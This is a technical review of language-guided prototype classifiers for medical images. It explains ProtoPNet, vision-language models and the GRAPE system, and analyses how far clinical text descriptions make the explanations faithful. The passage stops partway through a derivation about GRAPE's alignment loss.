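# Language-guided visual prototypes in medical image classification: what clinical text adds to the explanations

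## How prototype classifiers and vision-language models work

A prototype classifier is a neural network that labels an image by comparing its parts with learned reference patterns, called prototypes, and adding up the matches. Researchers have built such classifiers for mammograms, chest X-rays, skin photographs and other medical images, largely because the matches also serve as an explanation that a doctor can inspect. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted 486 studies that use prototypes of some kind in medical imaging, more than four fifths of them from 2024 or later. Language-guided classifiers, a recent branch of this work, tie each prototype to a clinical description, a short text on how a disease or finding looks, such as "irregular, asymmetric border". A finding is a visible sign that a clinician would name, such as fluid around a lung.

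The more familiar kind of explanation is a heatmap, which colours the regions of an image that most affected a network's output. Many heatmap methods are post-hoc, meaning they run on a trained network and play no part in its predictions. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes the output of these methods as an approximation of which regions mattered, and *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) warns that it may not match the network's actual decision process.

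Even an exact heatmap would not show which feature of the highlighted region mattered. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a photograph of a vase. Highlighting the vase may explain why a network labelled the picture "vase", but not why it called the pattern Roman rather than Asian. Similarly, a bright patch on the edge of a breast mass shows the radiologist where the evidence lies, but the radiologist still has to guess whether the outline, the density or something else counted.

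A prototype adds a comparison by showing the user, beside the region of the new image, a piece of a training image that the network treats as similar. This helps, but two dark patches may resemble each other in several ways. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) note in *This looks like what?* that a match does not show whether shape, colour or texture produced it. They write that even where prototypes agree with human intuition, "explicit semantics remain missing". The clinical description is supposed to explain what the resemblance means, which a clinician cannot learn from the heatmap or the prototype.

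### From an image to a class score

Later systems adapt the design of ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to tell apart bird species and car models. ProtoPNet classifies an image in four steps.

An encoder taken from an ordinary image-recognition network turns the image into a grid of patch vectors. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, and each cell holds a vector $z_{a,b}$ of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that summarises the visual content around position $(a,b)$.

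The network also stores $m$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$, each a vector of the same length as a patch vector. It measures the squared distance between every prototype and every patch vector, and converts the distance into a similarity:

$$s_j(a,b) = \log \frac{\lVert z_{a,b} - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z_{a,b} - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small positive constant $\epsilon$ keeps the result finite when the two vectors coincide. The similarity is high when a patch vector is close to the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The 49 values for one prototype form its similarity map, a grid showing how closely each part of the image matches that prototype. This grid looks much like a heatmap when it is enlarged to the size of the image and laid over it, but each prototype has its own.

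Next, the network reduces each map to a single number by keeping the highest value:

$$s_j = \max_{a,b} \, s_j(a,b)$$

This number measures how strongly the pattern appears somewhere in the image. A prototype therefore counts once, no matter how many patches match it, and a match in the corner of the image counts as much as one in the middle of the lesion.

The last part of the network, the task head, turns the prototype scores into class scores. In ProtoPNet it is a plain weighted sum:

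$$o_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{k,j}\, s_j$$

Here $w_{k,j}$ is the weight that connects prototype $j$ to class $k$. The sum has no constant term, so every part of a class score comes from some prototype. A softmax function converts the class scores into probabilities that sum to one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a skin classifier has two classes, melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and nevus (an ordinary mole), and two prototypes. One prototype represents an irregular border, and the other represents a regular network, the even mesh of brown lines common in harmless moles. A new image scores 0.82 on the border prototype and 0.31 on the network prototype. Under the formula above, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.79 and 2.75.

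| Prototype | Score | Melanoma (weight × score) | Nevus (weight × score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 0.82 | 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 | −1 × 0.82 = −0.82 |
| Regular network | 0.31 | −1 × 0.31 = −0.31 | 2 × 0.31 = 0.62 |
| Class score | | 1.33 | −0.20 |

The softmax gives a melanoma probability of $e^{1.33} / (e^{1.33} + e^{-0.20})$, or about 0.82. (The border score is also 0.82, but this is a coincidence.) A user can also work out how a different prototype score would have changed the probability. If the border prototype had scored only 0.31, both classes would have scored 0.31 and the melanoma probability would have been one half.

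This calculation doesn't use the words "irregular border". If someone renamed the first prototype "hair", every number in the table would stay the same. In a plain prototype classifier, the name is a person's interpretation of a vector, and the calculation doesn't test whether that interpretation is correct.

### Training and projection

The training of ProtoPNet has three stages. In the first, Chen and colleagues fix the weights of the task head and adjust the encoder and the prototypes together, so as to minimise

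$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 - \frac{\lambda_2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong classifications. In the other two, $z$ runs over the patch vectors of training image $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for its class; the bird model has ten for each species. The second term is small when each image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The third has a minus sign, so it decreases as the patches get farther from the prototypes of other classes.

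The method requires only a class label for each image, so nobody has to spend time marking beaks or wings. But without part labels, any pattern that separates the classes in the training data can become a prototype, whether or not a specialist would recognise it.

After the first stage a prototype is just a point in the space of patch vectors, and there may be no image that corresponds to it. The second stage, projection, repairs this. It replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class:

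$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \lVert z - p_j \rVert$$

where $Z_j$ contains all patch vectors from training images of that class. From then on the prototype is identical to the vector of a real patch in a real image, and the software can display that patch. To choose what to display, it computes the prototype's similarity map on the source image, takes the pixels in the top 5 per cent, and cuts out the smallest rectangle that encloses them. The picture a user sees is thus a crop drawn around the strongest responses, while the comparison itself runs on the vector.

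Chen and colleagues prove that moving the prototypes does not change a prediction, provided that each prototype moves only a little and the prediction was already confident. The second condition is demanding. With ten prototypes per class, the top two class scores must differ by nearly 14 points, while a single strong match in their examples contributes about 4 to 6.5 points. The theorem does not cover closer cases, so one has to measure accuracy again after projection.

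The third stage adjusts only the task head. The weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. A penalty then pushes the negative weights towards zero to avoid explanations by exclusion, in which a bird is assigned to one species because it lacks the marks of another. The −1 weights in the toy example would be unusually strong for a finished ProtoPNet. The main method in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) sets all such cross-class weights to exactly zero.

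Across six encoders, ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same encoder without prototypes.

### Early medical systems and concept bottleneck models

When Barnett and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on mammograms using only class labels, it reached high validation accuracy but based its predictions on regions with no relevant medical information. Their system, IAIA-BL, penalises prototypes that respond outside the areas a radiologist has marked as relevant. Detailed markings on 30 images were enough to improve both accuracy and explanations. IAIA-BL also scores each prototype by the average of its nine best matches among 196 patches, instead of the single best match. Each prototype represents a circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated (spiky) mass margin, and a second layer predicts malignancy from the scores for these three margin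 types. For chest X-rays, *XProtoNet* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) predicts the area where signs of each disease are likely to appear and learns prototypes from the features of that area. A prototype can then cover a region whose size varies with the disease, instead of one cell of a fixed grid.

The prototypes of IAIA-BL have clinical names because a radiologist had labelled the margin of every mass in the data. A concept bottleneck model also depends on such labels. It first scores named findings, then predicts the disease from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write this as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image to the findings and $f$ maps the findings to the prediction. On about 36,000 knee X-rays, their model scored ten findings, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and graded arthritis from them about as accurately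 as an ordinary network. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can correct that score and the model will recalculate the grade. Each score has a name because people choose the findings in advance and annotate the training images with them, but it need not come with a region or a reference image. A prototype classifier instead learns its own patterns and can show where they match, though the patterns start without names. The main attraction of getting those names from existing text is that it saves specialists the time of annotating findings on thousands of scans.

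### Comparing images with sentences

A vision-language model is a model trained on images paired with text, which places both in a space where they can be compared. It has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector; the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length, called a text embedding. The usual measure of agreement between an image vector $u$ and a text embedding $v$ is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the vectors and ignores their lengths:

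$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Contrastive training teaches the two encoders to agree. An early version came from medicine: *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (2020) used the text that doctors write about scans in their daily work, and trained the encoders to bring true image-text pairs closer together than random ones. The best-known version is CLIP, a general-purpose model from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), trained on 400 million pairs from the internet. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$. Of the $N \times N$ combinations, only the $N$ on the diagonal are real pairs. The loss is

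$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ij}/\tau}} + \log \frac{e^{c_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_{ji}/\tau}} \right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image $i$ from the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for text $i$. Lowering the loss raises the similarity of real pairs relative to mismatched pairs. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

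Once trained, such a model can classify images without any further examples. The user writes a sentence for each class, for instance "a photograph of a melanoma" and "a photograph of a nevus", and the text encoder turns the sentences into embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_K$. The probability of class $k$ for an image with vector $u$ is

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\cos(u,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{l} e^{\cos(u,t_l)/\tau}}$$

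The temperature $\tau$, which the model learns, controls how sharply the probabilities separate. When $\tau$ is low, a small difference in similarity can produce a confident probability. If the two cosines are 0.31 and 0.27, the first class gets a probability of about 0.64 at CLIP's starting value of 0.07, and about 0.98 at 0.01, the lowest value that CLIP's training allows.

Two medical models of this type recur in the systems described below. *BiomedCLIP* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model trained on 15 million figures and captions from scientific articles. Its text encoder had already been trained on biomedical papers. *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (Bannur, Hyland and colleagues, 2023) introduces BioViL-T, which was trained on chest X-rays and their reports, along with the patient's previous X-ray where one existed.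 Its training matched words with image patches as well as whole reports with whole images.

Classification by sentences resembles classification by prototypes because the model compares the image with a reference vector, the text embedding $t_k$. But CLIP compares $t_k$ with one vector for the entire image, whereas a prototype represents a patch, and a description such as "irregular border" applies to only part of the image. The patch-level matching in BioViL-T is closer to what prototypes require.

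The texts are also imperfect descriptions of the images. In the collection that Bannur and colleagues used, about 40 per cent of reports refer explicitly to an earlier scan, and a sentence like "Pneumonia is improving" could accompany almost any image that shows pneumonia. Contrastive training rewards any feature that distinguishes one image-text pair from another. High similarity between an image and a phrase is evidence that such images and phrases tend to occur together, which is weaker than evidence that the model has detected the finding.

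Looking up the nearest phrase for each ProtoPNet prototype doesn't work, because the ProtoPNet's encoder and the text encoder were trained separately. Their vectors are in unrelated spaces, so the cosine similarity between them is meaningless even if they have the same number of dimensions. A language-guided system has to build its prototypes in the space of a vision-language model or learn a mapping into it, often using an alignment loss, a training penalty that is small when a visual vector is close to the vector of its description.

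### Faithful and plausible explanations

Adding words to an explanation can make it more faithful or more plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the prediction, and plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

A network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays might learn to rely on a marker that portable machines, which hospitals use for the sickest patients, leave in the corner of the film. If a patient's high score came from that marker, an explanation that highlighted a cloudy area in the lower lung and labeled it "consolidation" would be plausible but unfaithful. It would convince a radiologist, especially if the patient did have pneumonia. An explanation that highlighted the marker would look absurd, but it would be faithful and far more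 useful, because it would reveal that the network is likely to fail at a hospital with different machines.

Chen and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet has an advantage here over post-hoc methods because the network uses the displayed similarities to classify the image. They are right about the arithmetic, since the contributions in the toy example, 1.64 and −0.31, add up exactly to the melanoma score. But the user sees only a highlighted region, a crop from a training image and, in a language-guided system, a phrase. Each of these is meant to represent the vector, and each may do so wrongly even when the sum is exact. Elhadri and colleagues report, for instance, that in medical applications the displayed prototypes and the input image can be spatially misaligned.

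Jacovi and Goldberg argue that methods called "inherently interpretable" need the same tests as post-hoc methods. They rule out asking doctors whether an explanation looks right, because doctors cannot know what the network computed and can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. They doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. How to measure faithfulness remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that researchers can assess it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

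The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is especially sharp for language-guided prototypes, because a fluent clinical phrase makes almost any match more plausible. The phrase makes the explanation more faithful only if it corresponds to what the prototype responds to, and testing this takes a separate experiment. Such experiments are rare even for prototypes without text. Of the 101 papers that Le and colleagues analysed in depth, 26 offer explicit explanations through image parts or similar cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful.

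## Where the clinical descriptions come from and how they are encoded

The phrase beside a prototype can mislead if it describes the disease badly or if the text encoder loses part of the phrase's meaning when turning it into a vector. Developers take these phrases from diagnostic checklists, radiology reports or language models, and how much experts check them varies widely.

### Checklists, reports and generated text

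Breast radiologists describe masses with the terms of BI-RADS, a standard reporting system that also grades the suspicion of cancer. On ultrasound, for example, a margin can be circumscribed (sharply outlined), indistinct, angular, microlobulated or spiculated. A circumscribed margin favours a benign mass, while the other four suggest that the mass may be invading its surroundings. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) built a cancer classifier on this vocabulary. For this classifier, a radiologist labelled the lesions in 1,875 ultrasound images with 15 BI-RADS terms. Dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, has similar criteria. *MedCORE* (2026) pairs its border criterion with the phrase "irregular, asymmetric border with notching".

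Reports contain much more text, but a lot of it is routine. In the chest CT collection that Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026) used in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, 59 per cent of the sentences in the validation reports appear word for word in at least 50 training reports, and many sentences only rule something out. The team had a language model rewrite each sentence as a list of findings, each with a status (present, absent or uncertain) and a location. For example, "No effusion. A 4 mm nodule in the right upper lobe." becomes an absent pleural effusion and a present lung nodule with its location and size. A physician on the team checked the output for 500 sentences and judged 92.2 per cent of the 709 extracted findings correct. In about half of the outright errors, a sentence that ruled out an abnormal lymph node became "lymph node, absent", which wrongly implies that the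 patient has no lymph nodes.

With the same encoders, this rewriting raised the average AUC over 18 findings from 0.635 when training on whole reports to 0.877 when training on the extracted findings. Training on single sentences gave 0.833. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random image with a finding above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Yalavarthi and Ratha (2024), in *Aligning Characteristic Descriptors with Images for Human-Expert-like Explainability*, had earlier used a language model to cut chest X-ray reports into single descriptors. Their classifier diagnosed pleural effusion from how well an image matched each descriptor. Its accuracy was 83.8 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent for a model that did not use descriptors.

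Language models can also supply the descriptions. In *XCoOp*, Bie, Luo and colleagues (2024) adapted CLIP to medical images by learning vectors that replace words in a prompt and pulling those vectors towards a prompt with clinical content. For two skin datasets, they took this content from expert annotations. The melanoma prompt includes an irregular pigment network, dots and globules, a blue-whitish veil and vascular structures. Two chest X-ray datasets had no such annotations, so the team asked GPT-4 which visual concepts best distinguish each disease and built the prompts from its answers. They report no expert check of those answers.

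Harmanani and colleagues checked their generated text, and their experience suggests that others should too. They asked a vision-language model to write a report for each training image. The reports were fluent but often wrong when the model received only the image. Adding the BI-RADS reporting guideline improved the style but did not fully correct the errors. The team therefore also gave the model the expert labels, and a radiologist reviewed every report. This made the text more reliable but used much of the specialist time that generated text is meant to save.

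Other recent systems use generated text where such a check is hard. *Knowledge-enhanced medical image classification via descriptive priors from large language models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) prompts medical vision-language models to describe each input image and combines the description with the image features. For a new patient, there are no expert labels with which to correct the description. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model how often each finding occurs in each disease. It does this for two datasets without labelled findings, so the estimates cannot be checked against the data.

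### Diseases, findings and criteria

The subject of the text affects what an explanation can name. XCoOp's melanoma prompt describes a disease and mentions several of its signs, but the text encoder turns the whole prompt into one vector. A close match therefore shows that the image resembles melanoma, but not which of those signs it contains.

A description of a finding, such as "pleural effusion", names something that a radiologist can look for at the marked place and accept or reject. An effusion has many possible causes, so the finding need not settle the diagnosis. Some systems do not clearly separate findings from diagnoses. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) ties prototypes to text for each finding, but in one of its two chest X-ray datasets the "findings" are forms of tuberculosis. The task there is to distinguish active tuberculosis from other illness and from health,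 so a prototype named "active tuberculosis" does little more than repeat the diagnosis.

A diagnostic criterion, such as the type of margin a mass has, can take several values. "Spiculated margin" is one of them, and under BI-RADS it raises the suspicion of cancer. A phrase like this is the most useful kind of name for a clinician who wants to follow the reasoning. However, the system needs a phrase for every value. If its only phrase for the border of a mole is "irregular, asymmetric border", it cannot describe a regular one.

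### What a frozen text encoder keeps and loses

Most of these systems freeze the text encoder, so training does not change its weights. GRAPE, for example, computes one BioViL-T embedding per finding and never alters it. The same phrase then always gives the same vector, and a small medical dataset cannot distort what the encoder learned from a much larger body of text. However, the embeddings lack any distinction the encoder failed to learn.

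The encoder's embedding of a phrase clearly captures which finding the phrase is about, but only weakly captures whether that finding is present. Durugöl and colleagues compared embeddings for 43 findings and their negations from their frozen encoder, a large general-purpose model. Two different findings had a median cosine similarity of 0.55, while a finding and its negation, such as "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", had a median of 0.84. For all 43 findings, the closest phrase to the negation was the finding itself.

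Words for size and degree cause similar trouble. "Lung mass" and "lung nodule" had a similarity of 0.88, although radiologists treat them as different findings, distinguished by size. When the team merged near-identical names, they needed a rule to keep "enlarged" separate from "reduced". The problem with negation remained when they trained a smaller version of the text encoder along with the rest of the system. For at least 41 of the 43 findings, the negated phrase was still closest to the finding itself. Replacing the general encoder with CXR-BERT, which was developed for chest X-ray reports, lowered the average classification AUC from 0.877 to 0.844.

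They give the encoder only the name of the finding, without the word "no", and use the finding's status (present or absent) to decide whether the scan counts as a positive or a negative example. When they ignored the status, the AUC for pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) fell from 0.948 to 0.736. Radiologists mention this finding mostly to rule it out, so thousands of scans without any fluid had been treated as positive examples.

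Medical vision-language models also handle negation poorly. In *NAST*, Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026) tested seven of them, including BiomedCLIP and BioViL-T, on 6,965 pairs of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. In one version of each question, the answers express an absent finding with a negation, such as "no cardiomegaly". In the other, they use a positive equivalent reviewed by two radiologists, such as "normal heart size". All seven models scored lower on the negated version, even though the correct answer was the same.

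Abbasi and colleagues also tested whether models notice changes to single details. The model has to pick the one true statement from a set of about five to seven. The false statements change the presence, location or severity of a finding, for instance by describing a small left pneumothorax (air around the lung) as large. BiomedCLIP picked the true statement 46.5 per cent of the time, and 52.7 per cent after extra training on negation, both well above guessing. These figures combine all three kinds of change, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from severity alone.

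When Durugöl and colleagues' system was trained only on the names of findings, it matched the name of a lung lobe to the correct lobe in only 24 per cent of cases. This rose to 92 per cent once the system had also learned from the locations stated in the reports.

A model may fail to recognise a finding even when its name is simple and positive. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues measured recognition with the F1 score, which balances missed findings against false alarms. Without further training, BiomedCLIP scored 44 per cent on skin findings and 12 per cent on blood-cell features. A network trained on expert labels scored 75 and 89 per cent, respectively.

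### How much the wording matters

*How Does Diverse Interpretability of Textual Prompts Impact Medical Vision-Language Zero-Shot Tasks?* (Wang, Liu and Arcucci, 2024) used GPT-4o to describe 15 chest diseases in six styles: the bare name, a list of typical signs, a list of visual attributes, plain English, a radiologist's summary and a formal medical description. GPT-4o also rated how interpretable each style was, from 3 out of 10 for the bare name to 10 for the formal medical description. No clinician rated the styles, and at least one description has an error that a clinician would probably have caught. The formal medical description of atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, places it in the left lower lobe, although it can occur in any lobe.

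The team then gave these texts to three vision-language models without retraining the models. BioViL is the predecessor of BioViL-T, and MedKLIP and KAD were also trained with medical knowledge bases. For the 14 diseases that occur in the training data, departing from a model's usual wording lowered the AUC by about 10 per cent on average. The fifteenth disease, COVID-19, was the exception because the training images predate the pandemic.

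| Model | Usual wording | Change in AUC with other wording, 14 known diseases | COVID-19 AUC, name only | COVID-19 AUC, best longer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL | "Findings suggesting" plus the name | +0.2% to −2.5% | 0.538 | 0.524 |
| MedKLIP | Short description | −18.5% in plain English, the closest style | 0.511 | 0.631 |
| KAD | Name only | −11.2% to −13.4% | 0.550 | 0.564 |

Of the three models, only MedKLIP gained much from the more interpretable texts on COVID-19, a disease the models had never seen and where a good description should help most. MedKLIP was also the only one that had learned from descriptive sentences. BioViL did best with the bare name. Newer systems are still sensitive to wording. The average AUC of Durugöl and colleagues' system drops from 0.877 to 0.803 when the prompt is the pair "X is present" and "X is not present" instead of the plain name of the finding.

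These losses may be smaller in a system that trains its prototypes to match a fixed embedding, because the visual side can adapt to the developers' wording. They matter more when a clinician later adds a finding by typing a new phrase, which GRAPE allows, because the system has not adapted to that phrase.

### Replacing the descriptions with random words

If descriptions raise accuracy, the cause may not be their meaning, because extra text also changes the vectors and the training in other ways. Replacing the descriptions with random words can test this.

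Using Derm7pt, a set of 1,011 dermoscopic images, Bie and colleagues compared the real clinical prompts with random words, a general prompt that only names the disease, and altered prompts that describe melanoma as having a typical pigment network and regular dots. The real prompts gave the highest AUC, but the differences are modest, since the whole chart spans only 0.72 to 0.80. Bie and colleagues conclude that the clinical knowledge "faithfully explains the model's decisions", which goes too far. The lower AUC with altered prompts suggests that the content of the text affects what the model learns, but an average over a dataset cannot show that the model detected an irregular pigment network in a particular patient's image.

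On natural images, the same kind of control has given less support to descriptions. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words and characters, and accuracy across eleven benchmarks was similar or better. With one version of CLIP, accuracy averaged 58.2 per cent with random words and 58.6 per cent with random characters. Random characters cannot describe an object, so CLIP must have identified it from the class name. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) removed the class names and compared a language model's descriptions of each class with descriptions assigned to classes at random. The two performed similarly, and on two datasets the random assignment was better. A third method, which selected descriptions for each class, consistently did best. Descriptions can therefore carry useful information, but those that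 a language model proposes for a class do not reliably help CLIP to recognise it.

If random words produce accuracy as high as real descriptions do, that accuracy is not evidence that the model used the descriptions' meaning. The descriptions may still be correct, but showing this requires a different test. Higher accuracy with real descriptions shows that their meaning mattered somewhere in training, but not that a given prototype responds to what its phrase names.

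All of these experiments used prompts for whole classes. The equivalent test for prototypes would be to swap the phrases between findings and train again. This would be worth doing for GRAPE, for example, which places a trainable matrix between the 768-number text embeddings and the prototypes. With only 14 findings, such a matrix can map their embeddings to any 14 directions, as long as no embedding is a weighted sum of the others. Swapped phrases could then fit the prototypes as closely as the correct ones, so a low alignment loss would not show that the prototypes are named correctly.

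## Training visual prototypes to match the descriptions

The simplest way to give a prototype a clinical name is to train it on images already labeled with that name. Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, did this without any text. Their system, CSR, learns several prototypes for each finding. GRAPE builds on CSR by adding descriptions, so comparing the two helps separate the text's contribution from that of the labels.

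### Learning prototypes from labels

For each training image, CSR needs labels for the findings present and the patient's disease, but nobody has to mark where the findings are.

Training starts with an encoder and a small extra layer that produces one map per finding. The system adjusts both until the maps predict which findings are present. A high value at some position then means that the patch there raised the score for that finding. CSR uses the maps to condense each image into one vector per finding:

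$$v_k = \sum_{a,b} \alpha_k(a,b)\, z_{a,b}$$

Here $z_{a,b}$ is the patch vector at position $(a,b)$. The weights $\alpha_k(a,b)$ come from the map for finding $k$ and sum to one. If a patch at the bottom of the left lung has most of the weight for effusion, $v_k$ is close to that patch's vector.

These vectors could already serve as reference patterns, but there is one for every finding in every training image, and they transfer poorly to new images. In an example from Huy and colleagues, a vector for "pacemaker" highlights the device on the X-ray it came from but not on two new X-rays.

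CSR therefore learns a much smaller set of prototypes, $M$ for each finding. It also learns a projector, a small network that maps the vectors into a space where different findings lie farther apart. One finding can look quite different in different patients, so a vector only has to be close to one of the $M$ prototypes for its finding. The similarity between a projected vector $v$ and finding $k$ is

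$$\text{sim}_k(v) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} q_{km}\,(p_{km} \cdot v), \qquad q_{km} = \frac{e^{\gamma\, p_{km} \cdot v}}{\sum_{m'} e^{\gamma\, p_{km'} \cdot v}}$$

All vectors have length one, so each product is a cosine similarity. The weight $q_{km}$ is largest for the closest prototype. Suppose a finding has two prototypes, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 to the new vector. At $\gamma = 5$, the value GRAPE uses, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the overall similarity is 0.87. This image barely moves the second prototype, which can still represent a different appearance of the same finding.

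For a vector $v$ from an image with finding $k$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{\lambda\, \text{sim}_k(v)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\lambda\, \text{sim}_j(v)}}$$

This is small when $v$ is closer to the prototypes of its own finding than to those of any other finding. (Both systems also include a small margin in the formula. In GRAPE, as Khanbayov and colleagues point out, the margin only shifts the loss by a constant and does not affect training.)

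After this stage, CSR replaces each prototype with the nearest projected vector from a training image, so that the prototype can be shown as a picture. It then trains the task head on the similarity scores. A prototype is named "effusion" because training pulled it only towards images labelled with effusion. The name is therefore as accurate as the labels, provided that the maps located the effusion and not something that often occurs with it.

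On TBX11K, a chest X-ray dataset for tuberculosis, Huy and colleagues took the prototype that contributed most to a tuberculosis prediction and checked whether its similarity map peaked inside an expert's box, a test known as the pointing game. CSR succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases and ProtoPNet in 8.8 per cent, although their macro-F1 scores were almost the same (94.4 and 94.1 per cent). Labels for findings can thus change what the prototypes respond to even when they hardly change accuracy. But the result depends heavily on the set-up. CSR succeeded in only 9.4 per cent of cases when Khanbayov and colleagues re-implemented it on this dataset with three findings instead of 14 and a slightly different way of counting hits.

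Huy and colleagues left text for future work, partly because most vision-language models learn from broad collections of images that may not suit medicine.

### How GRAPE adds text

GRAPE keeps most of CSR's training. Its encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network first trained on everyday photographs. GRAPE learns 100 prototypes per finding, each a vector of 256 numbers. It uses the text while learning these prototypes, when the encoder no longer changes.

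The developers write a description of each finding. For active tuberculosis it mentions "cavitary lesions, nodular opacities, and upper-lobe infiltrates". BioViL-T's frozen text encoder turns the description into an embedding $t_k$ of 768 numbers. Because this vector is in a different space from the prototypes, GRAPE also learns a matrix $W$ that maps it into theirs:

$$\hat{t}_k = \frac{W t_k}{\lVert W t_k \rVert}$$

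Khanbayov and colleagues call the result $\hat{t}_k$ a text anchor. The alignment loss is one minus the average cosine between a prototype and the anchor for its finding, taken over all $K$ findings and the $M$ prototypes of each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{1}{KM} \sum_{k,m} \cos(p_{km}, \hat{t}_k)$$

The loss is 0 if every prototype coincides with its anchor and 1 if every prototype is at right angles to its anchor. GRAPE adds this loss to the contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ with a nominal weight of 0.1, but the code applies the weight twice, so the effective weight is 0.01.

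The alignment loss compares prototypes with text, and only the contrastive loss connects the prototypes to images. GRAPE takes just the text encoder from BioViL-T and pairs it with an image encoder that has never been trained on text. GRAPE therefore links a sentence to a visual pattern only through the number $k$, which the developers assign to both the description and the label.

The description mentions "cavitary lesions", but the label doesn't record whether a patient has them. Some patients with active tuberculosis have no cavities, yet their images help shape the same prototypes, which are also trained to match that description. Nothing in the training checks whether the mention of cavities is correct for each image.

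One of GRAPE's three findings on TBX11K, "pulmonary tuberculosis", is in the dataset's list of findings, but no image has a positive label for it. The contrastive loss can therefore only push the finding's 100 prototypes away from images of the other two findings, and only the alignment loss pulls them toward anything. The prototypes still end up with the finding's name and a detailed description of "tree-in-bud opacities" and "miliary nodules".

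### What the alignment loss can teach

The derivation below uses the published equation to show that the link is weak. Khanbayov and colleagues do not report this result.

Let $\bar{p}_k$ be the average of the $M$ prototypes for finding $k$. Since the anchor is the same for all of them, the loss depends on the prototypes only through this average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(1 - \bar{p}_k \cdot \hat{t}_k\right)$$

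The anchor has length one, so the product $\bar{p}_k \cdot \hat{t}_k$ is at most $\lVert \bar{p}_k \rVert$, the length of the average prototype. It reaches this value when the anchor and the average point in the same direction.

As noted earlier, the matrix $W$ can usually arrange this for every finding at once. The equations $W t_k = \bar{p}_k$ have a solution whenever the text embeddings are linearly independent, which is almost guaranteed for 3 or 14 different descriptions in a space of 768 dimensions. The matrix has 256 × 768 = 196,608 adjustable numbers, while fixing the directions of 14 anchors imposes only 14 × 255 = 3,570 conditions. For any given set of prototypes, then, the lowest possible loss is

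$$\min_W \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(1 - \lVert \bar{p}_k \rVert\right)$$

The formula no longer contains the text embeddings. For example, if a finding has two prototypes 60 degrees apart, their average lies halfway between them and has a length of $\cos 30^\circ$, or about 0.866, so the lowest loss is 0.134. This minimum is the same whether the description is "blunting of the costophrenic angle", a typical sign of effusion, or unrelated text such as a recipe.

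Once $W$ has done its part, the loss can only fall further if the averages get longer, which happens when the prototypes for each finding move closer together. If $c$ is the mean cosine between pairs of prototypes for a finding, then

$$\lVert \bar{p}_k \rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\,c}{M}}$$

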